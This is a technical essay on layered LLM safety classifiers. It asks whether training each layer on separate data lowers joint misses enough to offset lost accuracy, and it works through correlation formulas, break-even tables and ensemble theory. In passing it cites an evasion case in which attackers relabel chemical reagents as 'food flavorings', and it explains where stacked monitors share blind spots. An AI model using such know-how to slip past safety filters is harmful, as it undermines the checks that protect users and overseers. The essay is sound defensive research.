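# Training stacked safety classifiers on separate data: accuracy lost and error independence gained

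## Stacked safety classifiers and the argument for giving each its own data

A safety classifier is a model that scores text for harm and blocks whatever scores above a threshold. Companies that offer large language models to the public put classifiers around the main model because attackers can get past the refusals it learned in training. Production systems often run several classifiers in sequence, in the hope that one blocks what another lets through. That works only if the classifiers fail on different inputs. If they all learned from the same labelled examples, they may well fail on the same inputs, so some engineers propose training each classifier on its own data. Each classifier then has fewer examples to learn from, unless the developer pays for more labelling. Whether separate data is worthwhile depends on how much accuracy each classifier loses and how much less often the classifiers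 fail together.

### What a safety classifier reads and how it learns

The simplest kind of safety classifier reads the user's request. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes one that classifies a prompt before the main model receives it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic system that adds a classifier for the response. It rescores the response at every token (a word or a fragment of one) and cuts it off once the score crosses the threshold.

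In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), the precision of fine-tuned classifiers (the share of flagged items that really were unsafe) rose to between 0.58 and 0.64 when they read the response as well as the prompt. This comparison may slightly overstate the benefit of adding the response, since all of these classifiers had trained with responses and none on prompts only. A response read alone can also mislead a classifier. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report that attackers had a model refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings". To address this, Anthropic replaced the two classifiers with a single one that reads the prompt and response together.

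An activation probe is a small classifier that scores a language model's internal activations for harm instead of reading text. These activations are lists of numbers that the model already computes as it processes a prompt, so running a probe takes almost no extra compute. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed probes that Google has since put into user-facing versions of Gemini.

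These classifiers all learn from texts labelled harmful or harmless. Training adjusts a classifier's parameters so that its scores match the labels as closely as possible. A guard model is a language model fine-tuned as a safety classifier. It starts from a general pretrained model, called its backbone, so it has a good command of language before training on the labels begins. The examples can come from people or machines. Sharma and colleagues wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content, and had a language model generate prompts and responses for each kind. To add variety, they then translated and paraphrased these examples and applied known attack techniques to them. Some classifiers use far fewer examples. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) presents a prompt classifier for Bangla trained on 1,664.

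Someone then has to choose the threshold. The Bangla classifier refuses a prompt when its estimated probability of harm reaches 0.43, and its developers keep a second setting at 0.35 for operators who want to catch more harmful prompts. The lower setting reduces the miss rate, the share of harmful inputs that the classifier lets through, but raises the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless inputs that it blocks. In *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, Kuamr, Birur and colleagues (2025) conjecture that every reduction in the harm that gets through leads to more blocked harmless content, less useful answers or delay. Moving a single classifier's threshold always trades misses against false alarms, but one classifier can do better than another on both. The newest system that Cunningham and colleagues tested was far cheaper to run than its predecessor and refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic, down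 from 0.073%, while human attackers found serious holes in it less than a third as often per attempt.

A fair comparison of two classifiers holds the false-alarm rate fixed and compares the misses. Cunningham and colleagues did this by setting their probe and each of their fine-tuned classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

### Why shared misses spoil a stack

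A stack is a series of safety classifiers, or layers, combined under the OR rule, which blocks content if any layer flags it. Harmful content gets through only when every layer misses it. The joint miss rate is the share of harmful inputs that get through.

Suppose a developer tests a two-layer stack on 1,000 harmful prompts, and each layer misses 100 of them. If the misses are independent, the second layer also misses about a tenth of the 100 prompts that got past the first, so about 10 get through and the joint miss rate is about 1%. If both layers miss the same 100 prompts, all 100 get through and the second layer adds no protection.

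Both patterns, or something close to them, occur in practice. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested layers on 560 proposed actions of AI agents that should have been blocked. Two chat models acting as judges each missed 10.5%. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed 1.1% of the actions, but both missed 5.2%. A layer of fixed text-matching rules missed more than either judge, 13.4%, but only 1.3% of the actions got past both it and one of the judges, about what independent errors would produce. No attacker was adapting to the layers in this test, so the results apply to ordinary cases and could be quite different under attack.

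The same arithmetic applies to AI safety more broadly. Defence in depth means having several protections, each meant to suffice alone, so that the system stays safe even if some fail. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten protections that each fail with probability 0.1. If the failures are independent, the probability that all ten fail together is one in ten billion. If they are perfectly correlated, it stays at 0.1 and nine of the ten protections are useless. How much defence in depth reduces risk therefore depends on how far the protections share failure modes, the conditions under which a technique may well fail.

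Dung and Mai then compare seven AI safety methods across seven such conditions. Three methods that are easy to adopt, all of which train a model on judgements from humans or other AI models, share almost all their failure modes. Dung and Mai attribute this largely to a common training pipeline. Their table, which they call exploratory, rests on argument and concerns the training of AI systems in general. It includes no measurements of classifiers. They conclude that research should often prefer a technique that fails in unusual conditions to one that fails less often but in the same conditions as the others. This reasoning applies directly to stacked classifiers, because training them on separate data accepts weaker layers in the hope that their failures will overlap less.

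False alarms combine in the opposite way to misses, because one layer is enough to block a harmless prompt. A stack's false-alarm rate is therefore at least that of its worst layer and can be as high as the sum of all the layers' rates. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, stacked seven safeguards and set each adjustable one to block only 1% of a collection of ordinary instructions. The stack refused 83% of harmless test prompts, compared with the 60% implied by measuring each safeguard separately. Training on separate data to make the layers' misses less alike may also make their false alarms less alike, and the stack would then refuse more harmless prompts. A developer with a fixed tolerance for refusals would have to raise the thresholds and accept more misses from each layer.

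Some chains of classifiers don't follow the OR rule. In Cunningham and colleagues' two-stage cascade, a classifier that uses little compute screens all traffic and passes about 10% of it to a more accurate one. Only the second can trigger a refusal, so harmful content escapes if either classifier misses it. For given miss rates, such a cascade catches the most harmful content when both classifiers miss the same items, so the argument here for separate data applies only to stacks that follow the OR rule.

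### Four arrangements of the training data

Suppose a developer has 20,000 labelled prompts for training two guard models, both of which will read the user's prompt. "Separate data" could then mean several easily confused things.

By default, both layers train on a shared pool of all 20,000 prompts. The layers will be near copies unless the developer varies something else, such as the backbone or the random seed. Anthropic's practice has been close to a shared pool. Sharma and colleagues trained their prompt and response classifiers on the same synthetic data, although the prompt classifier also trained on attempts to set up coded communication. Anthropic later used the same pipeline to train less compute-intensive classifiers, including activation probes.

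With a disjoint split, the developer deals the 20,000 prompts at random into two halves, and each layer trains on 10,000. No example trains both layers, but both halves still come from one source. If the pool has no prompts in Bangla, neither half has any. (Bagging, an older technique from machine learning, is a milder version: each model trains on a random sample drawn with replacement, so the samples overlap.)

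Separately sourced datasets are collected in different ways. For example, one might hold prompts from hired attackers and the other prompts that a language model generated from a written policy. The two datasets can have different gaps, which random halves of one pool can have only by chance. If the developer pays for 20,000 labels, each of the two layers gets 10,000 examples. Keeping 20,000 per layer doubles the labeling cost.

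In double labelling, two teams independently label the same 20,000 prompts, and each layer trains on one team's labels. The layers' data then differ only where the teams disagree. When an independent annotator relabelled 224 agent actions for one of the test sets that Yang used, 193 of the new labels matched the originals. At that rate, about 2,800 of the 20,000 prompts would carry different labels for the two layers. Double labelling might stop one team's mistakes from reaching both layers, but it doesn't add any kind of prompt that the pool lacks.

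| Arrangement | Labels the developer pays for | Examples per layer | What differs between the layers' data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared pool | 20,000 | 20,000 | Nothing |
| Disjoint split | 20,000 | 10,000 | Which examples chance assigned to each |
| Separately sourced, same budget | 20,000 | 10,000 | Content and labelling |
| Separately sourced, full size | 40,000 | 20,000 | Content and labelling |
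| Double labelling | 40,000 | 20,000 | Labels on disputed prompts |

Safety engineers recommended different data for redundant components before anyone stacked classifiers around chatbots, but they did not always say how the data should differ. *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* (2020) contrasts plain redundancy, two copies of a network with the same training data, with diversity, which engineers use against systematic faults that would affect both copies. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) recommends a different model, different learning data and a different development team for each component. This is closest to separate sourcing, but it changes the model and team as well as the data. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) also lists different training datasets, and notes that the independence of redundant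 learned components is hard to demonstrate. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025) refers to different subsets of data, which sounds more like splitting one dataset. Evidence that one of these arrangements works is weak evidence for the others.

### The argument in five premises

The case for giving each layer its own data runs as follows.

1. Layers that train on the same data tend, for that reason, to miss the same inputs.
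2. Layers that train on different data have misses that are less alike.
3. Less alike misses lower the joint miss rate.
4. This gain is larger than the harm from the accuracy that each layer loses.
5. No cheaper method makes the layers' misses equally independent.

If all five hold, a developer whose stack uses the OR rule should train each classifier on its own data. The following sections test each of the five, and the answers may differ between a disjoint split and separately sourced data.

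Overlapping misses alone do not establish the first premise, which is a claim about causes. Some inputs are hard for any classifier, and Yang could attribute from 31.8% to 61.8% of the overlap between judges to such difficulty, depending on the estimation method and the definition of a miss. Alotaibi and Ahmed point to another possible cause. Apart from two probes, the trained members of their stack shared no training data, but all of them were built around the same language model, and an attack that disrupts that model may also disrupt the safeguards.

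Even if shared data causes shared misses, the second premise can fail for a disjoint split, because two random halves of a large pool are very similar. The third premise follows almost entirely from arithmetic if each layer's miss rate stays fixed, though the extra false alarms complicate it.

Most of the dispute is about the fourth premise. In an invented example using the same 1,000 harmful test prompts, two layers trained on a shared pool of 20,000 examples each miss 100 prompts, 50 of which are the same. If the pool is split so that each layer trains on 10,000 examples, each misses 130. The split then helps only if fewer than 50 prompts get past both layers, so the share of each layer's misses that the other also misses has to fall from 50% to below about 38%. Whether it does depends on how much accuracy each layer loses with half the data and how different the layers' errors become,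 both of which a developer can measure.

The fifth premise is easy to overlook. The Byzantine fault tolerance paper names different random initialization as an alternative to different subsets of data, and a new random seed needs no new labels. Cunningham and colleagues trained an activation probe on data from the same distribution as their fine-tuned classifiers, yet on attack transcripts its scores agreed less with those of the small fine-tuned classifier than the scores of two fine-tuned classifiers agreed with each other. If changing what a classifier reads makes its errors as independent as changing its training data does, separate data would be a poor choice even if the first four premises were true.

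## The joint miss rate of two layers, and the break-even point for splitting

φ (phi) is the usual measure of the correlation between two yes/no outcomes, here whether each layer misses a given input. It is 1 if the layers miss exactly the same inputs and 0 if their misses are independent.

### The formula

Suppose both layers have the same miss rate, m. A correlation is a covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations. The covariance of the misses is the joint miss rate minus m², the rate that independent misses would produce. A yes/no outcome with probability m has a variance of m(1 − m), and since both layers have the same variance, the product of their standard deviations is m(1 − m) too. Rearranging gives

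joint miss rate = m² + φ·m(1 − m)

If each layer misses 10% of harmful inputs and φ is 0.60, the joint miss rate is 0.01 + 0.60 × 0.09 = 0.064, or 6.4%, compared with 1% for independent misses and 10% for identical ones. Of every 100 harmful inputs that get past the first layer, the second misses 64 and catches 36. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that correlation shrinks the benefit of a second layer but doesn't remove it as long as that layer blocks anything the first one admits. A developer can also calculate φ from test results. For example, the two judges in Yang's test that each missed 10.5% have a φ of about 0.43.

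If the layers have different miss rates, m₁ and m₂, the formula becomes

joint miss rate = m₁m₂ + φ·√(m₁(1 − m₁)·m₂(1 − m₂))

Both versions are exact if the two layers score the same input. A safeguard that rewrites the prompt before the next one sees it breaks this condition, but a classifier that only reads and blocks doesn't. It also doesn't matter whether the classifiers run side by side or one after the other. Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou (2025), in *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, find that both arrangements of two medical tests have the same error rates, but testing in sequence uses fewer tests.

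Unequal miss rates stop φ from reaching 1. If one layer misses 5% of harmful inputs and the other misses 20%, both can miss at most 5%, so φ is at most 0.46. *A Linear Relationship between Correlation and Cohen's Kappa for Binary Data* (2024) gives the general limit, which equals 1 only when the two rates are equal. A low φ can therefore hide a large overlap in misses. One judge in Yang's test missed only 8 of the 560 actions when an escalation to a human counted as a catch. Its φ with another judge was only 0.25, even though the other judge missed 6 of those 8 as well.

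*Measuring Dependence between Events* (2024) concludes from limits like these that φ is not a particularly useful measure for events. The objection matters less when the training data is split evenly, because both layers lose the same number of examples and their miss rates should stay similar. It is still a good reason to report the joint miss rate and not just φ.

### What a split has to achieve

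A developer should compare two half-data layers with two full-data layers, because comparing them with a single classifier makes splitting look better than it is. Suppose, again with assumed numbers, that halving the data raises each layer's miss rate from 10% to 12% and leaves φ at 0.60. The joint miss rate is then 7.8%, which is lower than the 10% for one full-data classifier but higher than the 6.4% for two full-data layers. The improvement over one classifier comes entirely from adding a second layer, and splitting the data makes that improvement smaller.

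Write m and φ for the full-data pair, and m′ and φ′ for the half-data pair. With all false-alarm rates held fixed for now, the split pays if

m′² + φ′·m′(1 − m′) < m² + φ·m(1 − m)

Calling the right-hand side J, the joint miss rate of the full-data pair, and solving for φ′ gives the break-even condition:

φ′ < (J − m′²) / (m′(1 − m′))

In the example this is (0.064 − 0.0144) / 0.1056, so φ has to fall from 0.60 to below about 0.47. The share of each layer's misses that the other layer also misses has to fall from 64% to about 53%, a reduction by the same factor of 1.2 by which the misses grew.

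The table repeats the calculation for other cases. All the miss rates, values of φ and increases in misses are assumed.

| Full-data miss rate | Full-data φ | Full-data joint miss rate | Break-even φ if misses rise by a fifth | Break-even φ if misses rise by half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.30 | 0.6% | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| 2% | 0.60 | 1.2% | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| 10% | 0.30 | 3.7% | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| 10% | 0.60 | 6.4% | 0.47 | 0.33 |
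| 10% | 0.80 | 8.2% | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| 30% | 0.30 | 15.3% | 0.10 | below zero |
| 30% | 0.60 | 21.6% | 0.38 | 0.05 |

When misses are rare, the break-even φ is roughly the old φ divided by the factor by which misses grew. The requirement is stricter for weak classifiers. If two layers have a 30% miss rate and a φ of 0.30, and splitting the data raises each layer's miss rate by half, to 45%, they would jointly miss about 20% even if fully independent, compared with 15.3% for the full-data pair. In general, even full independence cannot offset the added misses once m′ exceeds the square root of J. For the layers with a 10% miss rate and a φ of 0.60, this happens at a half-data miss rate of about 25%.

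A lower φ does not by itself show that a split worked. Suppose each full-data layer misses 100 of 1,000 harmful prompts, with 64 in common. After the split, each layer still misses its original 100, plus 20 new ones that the other layer catches. φ falls from 0.60 to 0.47, but the same 64 prompts still get through both layers.

Yang observed the reverse. Adding a pack of cloud-service patterns to the rule layer cut its miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% (counting escalations to a human as misses). None of the newly caught actions had got past any of the three-judge stacks, so the pack added nothing to those stacks, and the rule layer's misses became more correlated with the judges'. Both cases are reasons to count the inputs that get past both layers, which takes a fairly large test set. With 1,000 harmful prompts, a joint miss rate of 6.4% has a 95% margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points,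 although running both stacks on the same prompts makes the comparison somewhat more precise.

### The cost in false alarms

The break-even condition above leaves out harmless traffic. A two-layer stack's false-alarm rate is the sum of the layers' rates minus the share of harmless inputs that both flag. If each layer has a false-alarm rate of a, and φₕ is the correlation between their false alarms,

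stack false-alarm rate = 2a − a² − φₕ·a(1 − a)

If we assume each layer blocks 1% of harmless inputs, the stack blocks about 1.4% of them when φₕ is 0.60 and about 2.0% when it is 0. An operator who receives a million harmless prompts a day would wrongly block roughly 14,000 in the first case and 20,000 in the second.

The best pair of layers would miss different harmful inputs but wrongly flag the same harmless ones. Medical statisticians have long treated these two kinds of overlap as separate quantities. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, explain that under the OR rule, negative correlation among people who have the disease raises detection, while positive correlation among people who don't have it reduces false alarms. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a sheep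 disease, uses one covariance for detection and another for false alarms. There is no obvious reason why training on separate data should lower only the correlation on harmful inputs.

Agreement on harmless inputs can save a lot. Alotaibi and Ahmed's seven safeguards, whose separately measured refusals covered 60% of the harmless test prompts, would have covered 81% if those refusals had been independent and 39%, the rate of the most restrictive safeguard, if they had overlapped completely. (The assembled stack refused even more than the independent figure, but two of its members change what the main model generates, which an ordinary classifier doesn't do.)

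If the two layers' false alarms were fully independent, each layer could block at most 0.7% of harmless inputs, down from 1%, to keep the stack's false alarm rate at 1.4%. The number of additional harmful inputs each layer would then miss depends on how the classifier's scores are distributed.

This rough estimate assumes that the scores of harmful and harmless inputs follow normal curves of equal spread, and that φ falls equally for misses and false alarms. The half-data layers then break even with each one blocking about 0.89% of harmless inputs. At that setting, each layer misses 12.9% of harmful inputs instead of 12%, and φ has to fall below about 0.42 instead of 0.47. The extra false alarms therefore make the test for splitting noticeably harder to pass, but it is still the same kind of test.

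### Comparing stacks at the same false-alarm rate

Holding the stack's false-alarm rate fixed can reverse a conclusion, as it did in Karne (2026), *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*. Karne tested four guard models and three classifiers that read the main model's activations. The test set was 344 harmful requests that the main model refused when they were worded bluntly but answered when they were worded more softly. Each classifier's threshold blocked 1% of 10,000 harmless WildChat prompts.

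At those thresholds the best single classifier, gpt-oss-safeguard, missed 153 of the requests. Pairing it with another guard model, WildGuard, cut the joint misses to 108, but the pair blocked 1.8% of harmless prompts. When Karne let gpt-oss-safeguard alone block the same share of harmless prompts, it missed 116, so most of the improvement came from blocking more prompts rather than from adding a second layer.

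Karne then tightened the thresholds until each pair blocked at most 1% of the harmless prompts. The best pair missed 163 harmful prompts, with a 95% interval of 145 to 180, and none of the 21 possible pairs did better than the best classifier alone. Independence would hardly have helped, because if the misses of WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard had been independent at these thresholds, the pair would still have missed 149, four fewer than gpt-oss-safeguard alone.

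These requests are unusually hard and the classifiers differ a lot in quality, so a second layer could still help in other settings at a fixed false-alarm rate. Under the normal-curve assumption, if a single layer misses 10% at a 1% false-alarm rate, two such layers with independent errors jointly miss about 2.3% once their thresholds are tightened so that the stack as a whole blocks 1% of harmless traffic. If φ is 0.60 for both misses and false alarms, the joint miss rate is about 8.0%. The simple formula gives 6.4%, which overstates the value of a second layer because it lets the stack block more harmless traffic than the single layer does. Lower correlation can still reduce the joint miss rate a lot when the layers are good and about equally so.

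A stricter threshold also adds more misses for some classifiers than for others. In Karne's test, lowering the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.5% raised WildGuard's misses from 177 to 221, but raised those of Latent Guard, an activation-based classifier, only from 261 to 278. A developer therefore can't apply one standard correction and has to set the thresholds again for each stack.

Both stacks also have to be calibrated on the same harmless prompts. The thresholds that blocked 1% of WildChat blocked between 2.0% and 3.6% of LMSYS-Chat-1M, another collection of chatbot conversations. If one team calibrates its split stack on WildChat and another calibrates its full-data stack on LMSYS-Chat-1M, both can report a 1% false-alarm rate, but comparing their stacks would not be fair.

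### The third premise in limiting cases

The formula confirms the third premise, that the joint miss rate falls as the layers' misses become less alike, provided each layer's own miss rate stays fixed. The joint miss rate is linear in φ. For two layers with 10% miss rates, every drop of 0.1 in φ lowers it by 0.9 percentage points. Extreme cases show how much this reduction could help a developer considering splitting the data.

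Splitting can help most when two layers trained on the full data would miss the same inputs. If the split raises each layer's miss rate from 10% to 12%, the joint miss rate still falls as long as φ drops from 1 to below 0.81. However, this is also the case where giving one layer a different backbone or a different kind of input could most easily reduce the overlap, without any loss of training data.

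If the full-data layers already miss independently, a split that costs any accuracy can lower the joint miss rate only if it makes φ negative. With the same rise in miss rate from 10% to 12%, φ would have to fall below −0.04. This is possible, since two layers that each miss 10% would have a φ of −0.11 if they had no misses in common. But a negative φ requires each layer to do better than usual on the inputs the other misses.

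A much weaker second layer adds little even if its misses are independent of the first layer's. If one layer misses 10% and the other misses 50%, the joint miss rate is at best 5% unless their misses are negatively correlated. Yang's rule layer missed 52.9% on one set of test cases, most of them from cloud services and software infrastructure.

When two layers share a fixed false-alarm rate, adding a weak layer can increase the number of misses. Llama Guard 3, the least sensitive guard model in Karne's test, on its own missed 321 of the 344 requests. Combined with gpt-oss-safeguard at a shared 1% false-alarm rate, the two jointly missed 216, exactly the number expected if their errors were independent. gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed only 153. Llama Guard 3 used up part of the false-alarm allowance but caught little. Splitting the training data could cause the same problem if it leaves one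 layer with too few examples or poor ones.

With three or more layers, the φ values for each pair no longer determine the joint miss rate. Three layers that each miss 10%, with a φ of 0.60 between every two of them, could jointly miss anything from 2.8% to 6.4%, so the developer has to run the whole stack to measure the rate. When Yang did this, counting escalations as misses, two judges jointly missed 35 of the 560 actions. Adding a third judge from the same vendor reduced this only to 32, and a fourth, from another vendor, reduced it to 19. Adding the rule layer left 2 misses, which is too few for a precise estimate, but the reduction was much larger than the one from the third judge.

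If thresholds stay fixed, adding a layer cannot let more harmful content through, as Böttcher and colleagues show for any number of medical tests under the OR rule. But five layers that each independently block 1% of harmless inputs would together block 4.9%, and splitting 20,000 training examples among them without overlap would leave each with only 4,000. When Karne stacked all seven classifiers and limited the stack to blocking 1% of harmless inputs, it missed 184 of the harmful requests, more than either the best pair or the best single classifier.

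## What the ambiguity and bias–variance–covariance decompositions say about a stack

The break-even condition gives the φ that a split has to reach, but not how likely the split is to reach it. That depends on how much of the layers' shared error comes from their shared data. Ensemble learning, which combines several models trained for the same task, has an exact answer for ensembles that average their members' outputs. A stack doesn't average its layers' outputs, so only some of these results carry over.

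### The ambiguity decomposition

Take M models that each score the same prompt. Write fᵢ for the score of model i, f̄ for the average score and y for the correct one, which is 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a harmless one. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, showed that

(f̄ − y)² = average of (fᵢ − y)² − average of (fᵢ − f̄)²

The squared error of the average prediction equals the members' average squared error minus the ambiguity, which is the spread of their predictions around the average prediction.

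To prove the identity, we write fᵢ − y as (fᵢ − f̄) + (f̄ − y) and square it, which gives (fᵢ − f̄)² + 2(fᵢ − f̄)(f̄ − y) + (f̄ − y)². When we average over the members, the middle term vanishes because the deviations fᵢ − f̄ add up to zero. Rearranging the remaining terms gives the identity.

For example, if two classifiers score a harmful prompt 0.9 and 0.5, their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.13. The average score is 0.7 and the ambiguity is 0.04, so the squared error of the average score is 0.13 − 0.04 = 0.09.

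Since ambiguity can't be negative, the squared error of the averaged prediction is never larger than the average squared error of the members. This guarantee compares an ensemble with its own members, not with an ensemble trained on all the data, so it doesn't show that splitting the data helps. A split usually raises both the members' error and their ambiguity, and Krogh and Vedelsby conjectured that the ambiguity could rise more. In their small test with five networks and 200 examples, withholding a different 40 examples from each network gave the same error as training all five on all 200. In other set-ups, withholding examples sometimes lowered the error and sometimes raised it.

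### Bias, variance and covariance

Ambiguity describes models that already exist. To predict the effect of different training data, one has to average over all the datasets the developer might have drawn. Ueda and Nakano (1996), in *Generalization error of ensemble estimators*, derived the resulting formula, which Brown, Wyatt and Tiňo (2005), in *Managing Diversity in Regression Ensembles*, give as

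expected squared error of the average = bias² + variance/M + (1 − 1/M)·covariance

Bias is the gap between a member's expected score and the correct score, averaged over the members. Variance measures how much one member's score for a given input varies between training runs. Covariance measures how much two members' scores vary together.

The proof uses two standard facts. The expected squared error of any prediction is its squared bias plus its variance, and the variance of an average of M quantities is 1/M² times the sum of their M variances and the M(M − 1) covariances between them. Brown and colleagues note that Markowitz published an equivalent formula in 1952 for investment portfolios, where spreading money over several shares reduces risk little if they all fall together.

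For two layers, the error is bias² plus half the variance plus half the covariance. The table applies this to a harmful prompt with assumed numbers. Each full-data layer has an expected score of 0.90, so its bias is −0.10.

| Training data | Bias² | Variance | Covariance | Error of one layer | Ambiguity | Error of the averaged pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared pool | 0.0100 | 0.020 | 0.012 | 0.0300 | 0.004 | 0.0260 |
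| Halves, same bias | 0.0100 | 0.026 | 0 | 0.0360 | 0.013 | 0.0230 |
| Halves, larger bias | 0.0144 | 0.026 | 0 | 0.0404 | 0.013 | 0.0274 |

If halving the data raises each layer's variance by 30% and doesn't change its bias, the split helps, because removing the covariance lowers the error by more than the extra variance raises it. If the smaller datasets also lower the expected score from 0.90 to 0.88, the pair does worse than it did before the split.

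The ambiguity is 0.013 in both cases, so a developer who measured only how much the half-data layers disagree couldn't tell the good split from the bad one. Brown and colleagues show why more disagreement isn't automatically better. The members' variance is part of both their average error and their ambiguity, so raising it raises both.

### The covariance that a split removes

Training runs differ in their data and in their random seed, which determines, for example, the order of the examples. Suppose two layers train on the same data with independent seeds. For any one dataset, only the seeds make the layers' scores vary, so the scores vary independently. All the covariance between them therefore comes from the choice of dataset.

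To make this exact, write g(x; D) for the seed-averaged prediction, the average score that all possible seeds would give input x after training on dataset D. By the law of total covariance,

covariance at x = variance of g(x; D) over draws of D

If the layers train on independently drawn datasets instead, the covariance is zero. The bias remains, because each layer's expected score depends on how that layer trains, not on the other layer's data.

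In the table, each full-data layer's variance of 0.020 would consist of 0.012 from the data and 0.008 from the seed. Averaging two layers halves the seed part even if the data isn't split. This can help a lot. Opitz and Maclin (1999) found in *Popular Ensemble Methods* that networks trained on all the data with different starting weights often did as well as bagging.

With bias unchanged, a split therefore lowers the averaged pair's error only if the variance of a half-data layer is smaller than the variance of a full-data layer plus the covariance. If the seed part stays the same, the part due to the data must grow by less than a factor of two. In the table it grows by half, from 0.012 to 0.018. In many standard statistical models, variance is inversely proportional to the number of examples, so halving the data doubles it. The half-data pair then has the same error as the full-data pair,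 and any increase in bias makes it worse.

In *Bias, Variance and the Combination of Least Squares Estimators*, Meir (1994) calculated exactly how splitting the training data affects the bias and variance of an average of linear models fitted by least squares. Splitting never reduced the bias. By his formulas, with ten examples per parameter, the average of two models, each trained on half the data, has 12.5% more variance than one model trained on all of it. With 100 examples per parameter, it has only 1% more.

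Splitting does help when data is scarce and noisy. Suppose there are 80 examples for 100 parameters, the true relationship is linear, and the noise is as strong as the signal. Meir's formulas give an expected squared error of 4.2 for a model trained on all the data and 0.81 for the average of two models trained on half each. But always predicting zero would give an error of 1.0, so most of this improvement comes from how badly the full-data model overfits.

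Regularisation, a penalty that keeps a model from fitting the noise, is another remedy for overfitting. Sollich and Krogh (1995), in *Learning with ensembles*, added it to a similar linear model and found that smaller and less overlapping training sets lowered the ensemble's error only when its members had too little regularisation. Even with ideal training-set sizes, a large ensemble of this kind only matched a single well-regularised model trained on all the data. In a ten-member ensemble, enough randomness in training also made withholding data wasteful, because the members already differed.

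Sollich and Krogh expected most of their conclusions to hold at least qualitatively for nonlinear models. If so, a developer who already tunes each guard model to avoid overfitting has less to gain from splitting the training data. But guard models have far more parameters than training examples, and the linear results can't be used to predict how much the models' variance rises when each trains on half as much data.

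### Why halves of one pool still share errors

The covariance disappears only if the two datasets are independent draws. Random halves of a pool are independent samples from the process that filled it, but the developer set up that process only once. The developer's decisions about where to look for harmful prompts, which languages to include and what counts as harmful affect both halves.

Suppose labellers are told to mark a request as harmful only if it names a weapon. Every label in both halves then follows this rule, so both layers may learn to pass requests that describe a weapon without naming it, however the examples are split.

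The same calculation applies if we also treat the developer's way of collecting the data as random. The covariance between two layers trained on a shared pool then has a part due to the collection choices and a part due to which examples those choices happened to produce. A disjoint split removes only the part due to sampling. Separately sourced data can also reduce the part due to collection choices, provided that the second team makes its own choices rather than copying the first team's instructions.

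When a developer has a single pool, the collection choices are fixed and create a bias that both layers share. A larger pool reduces sampling error but doesn't necessarily reduce this bias. Splitting a large pool may therefore remove very little of the layers' shared error, because most of it may come from how the developer collected the data.

### Difficulty and joint misses

Since blocking is a yes/no decision, a developer cares about the chance of a miss more than about squared error. The difficulty of an input, θ, is the probability that a classifier trained in a given way misses it. If two layers use the same training method with independent data and seeds, both miss that input with probability θ². Averaging over all harmful inputs gives

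joint miss rate = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ across inputs

This identity comes from software engineering, where it explained why independently written programs fail on the same inputs. The average difficulty is just the miss rate m, so independent training adds the variance of difficulty to the m² that fully independent misses would produce. Comparing this with the formula for φ gives

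φ = variance of θ / (m(1 − m))

Suppose that 900 of 1,000 harmful prompts have a difficulty of 0.05 and the other 100 have a difficulty of 0.55. On average, each layer misses 45 of the easy prompts and 55 of the hard ones, so m is 10%. An average of 2.25 easy prompts and 30.25 hard ones get past both layers, for a total of 32.5. If the misses were independent, only 10 would. φ is 0.25 even though the layers share no training data.

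Misses stay correlated in this way unless every input is equally hard. It also follows that φ can't fall below zero when both layers train in the same way on independent samples. If two layers trained on the full data already miss independently, a random split that lowers their accuracy can't reduce the stack's misses, because that would require a negative φ.

Separately sourced data can do better, because an input can then have a different difficulty for each layer, θ₁ and θ₂. The joint miss rate is then m₁m₂ plus the covariance of θ₁ and θ₂ across inputs. That covariance is small if inputs that are hard for one layer are about as hard as usual for the other, and negative if they are easier than usual.

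Layers trained on the same data miss together more often than the identity implies. The probability of missing an input, taken over random seeds, depends on the training dataset, and the variance of that probability across datasets adds to the joint miss rate. Splitting the data between layers removes this term but raises θ.

In the example, assume that half of the possible datasets make the miss probability 0.35 for the hard prompts and the other half make it 0.75. The average is still 0.55, but the variance is 0.04, so a full-data pair misses 4 more prompts than before, or 36.5 in all. Suppose halving the data raises the difficulty of the easy prompts from 0.05 to 0.06 and of the hard ones from 0.55 to 0.60. The half-data pair then misses 39.2 prompts, so more harmful content gets through even though φ has fallen from 0.29 to 0.26. If the difficulties had risen only to 0.055 and 0.57, the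 half-data pair would have missed 35.2 prompts, fewer than the full-data pair.

Attackers can increase the effect of variance in difficulty by choosing which prompts to send. If half of the harmful prompts were hard ones instead of a tenth, each layer in the first example would miss 30%, and the second layer would miss 51% of the harmful prompts that got past the first, up from 32.5%. Training another classifier on fresh data from the same source adds practically no protection against an input that almost every classifier of this type misses.

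### Diversity for other measures of error

Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, extended the averaging results beyond squared error. Leaving aside noise in the labels, they proved that

expected loss = average bias + average variance − diversity

for a whole family of loss functions. The family includes squared error, the Poisson loss and cross-entropy, a standard loss for training classifiers. Diversity here is the expected ambiguity, measured with the loss in question.

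The result is exact only if the ensemble uses the combination rule that matches the loss. For squared error, that rule is the ordinary average. For cross-entropy, it is averaging the scores' log-odds, which combines scores of 0.70 and 0.97 into about 0.90, whereas the ordinary average gives 0.835.

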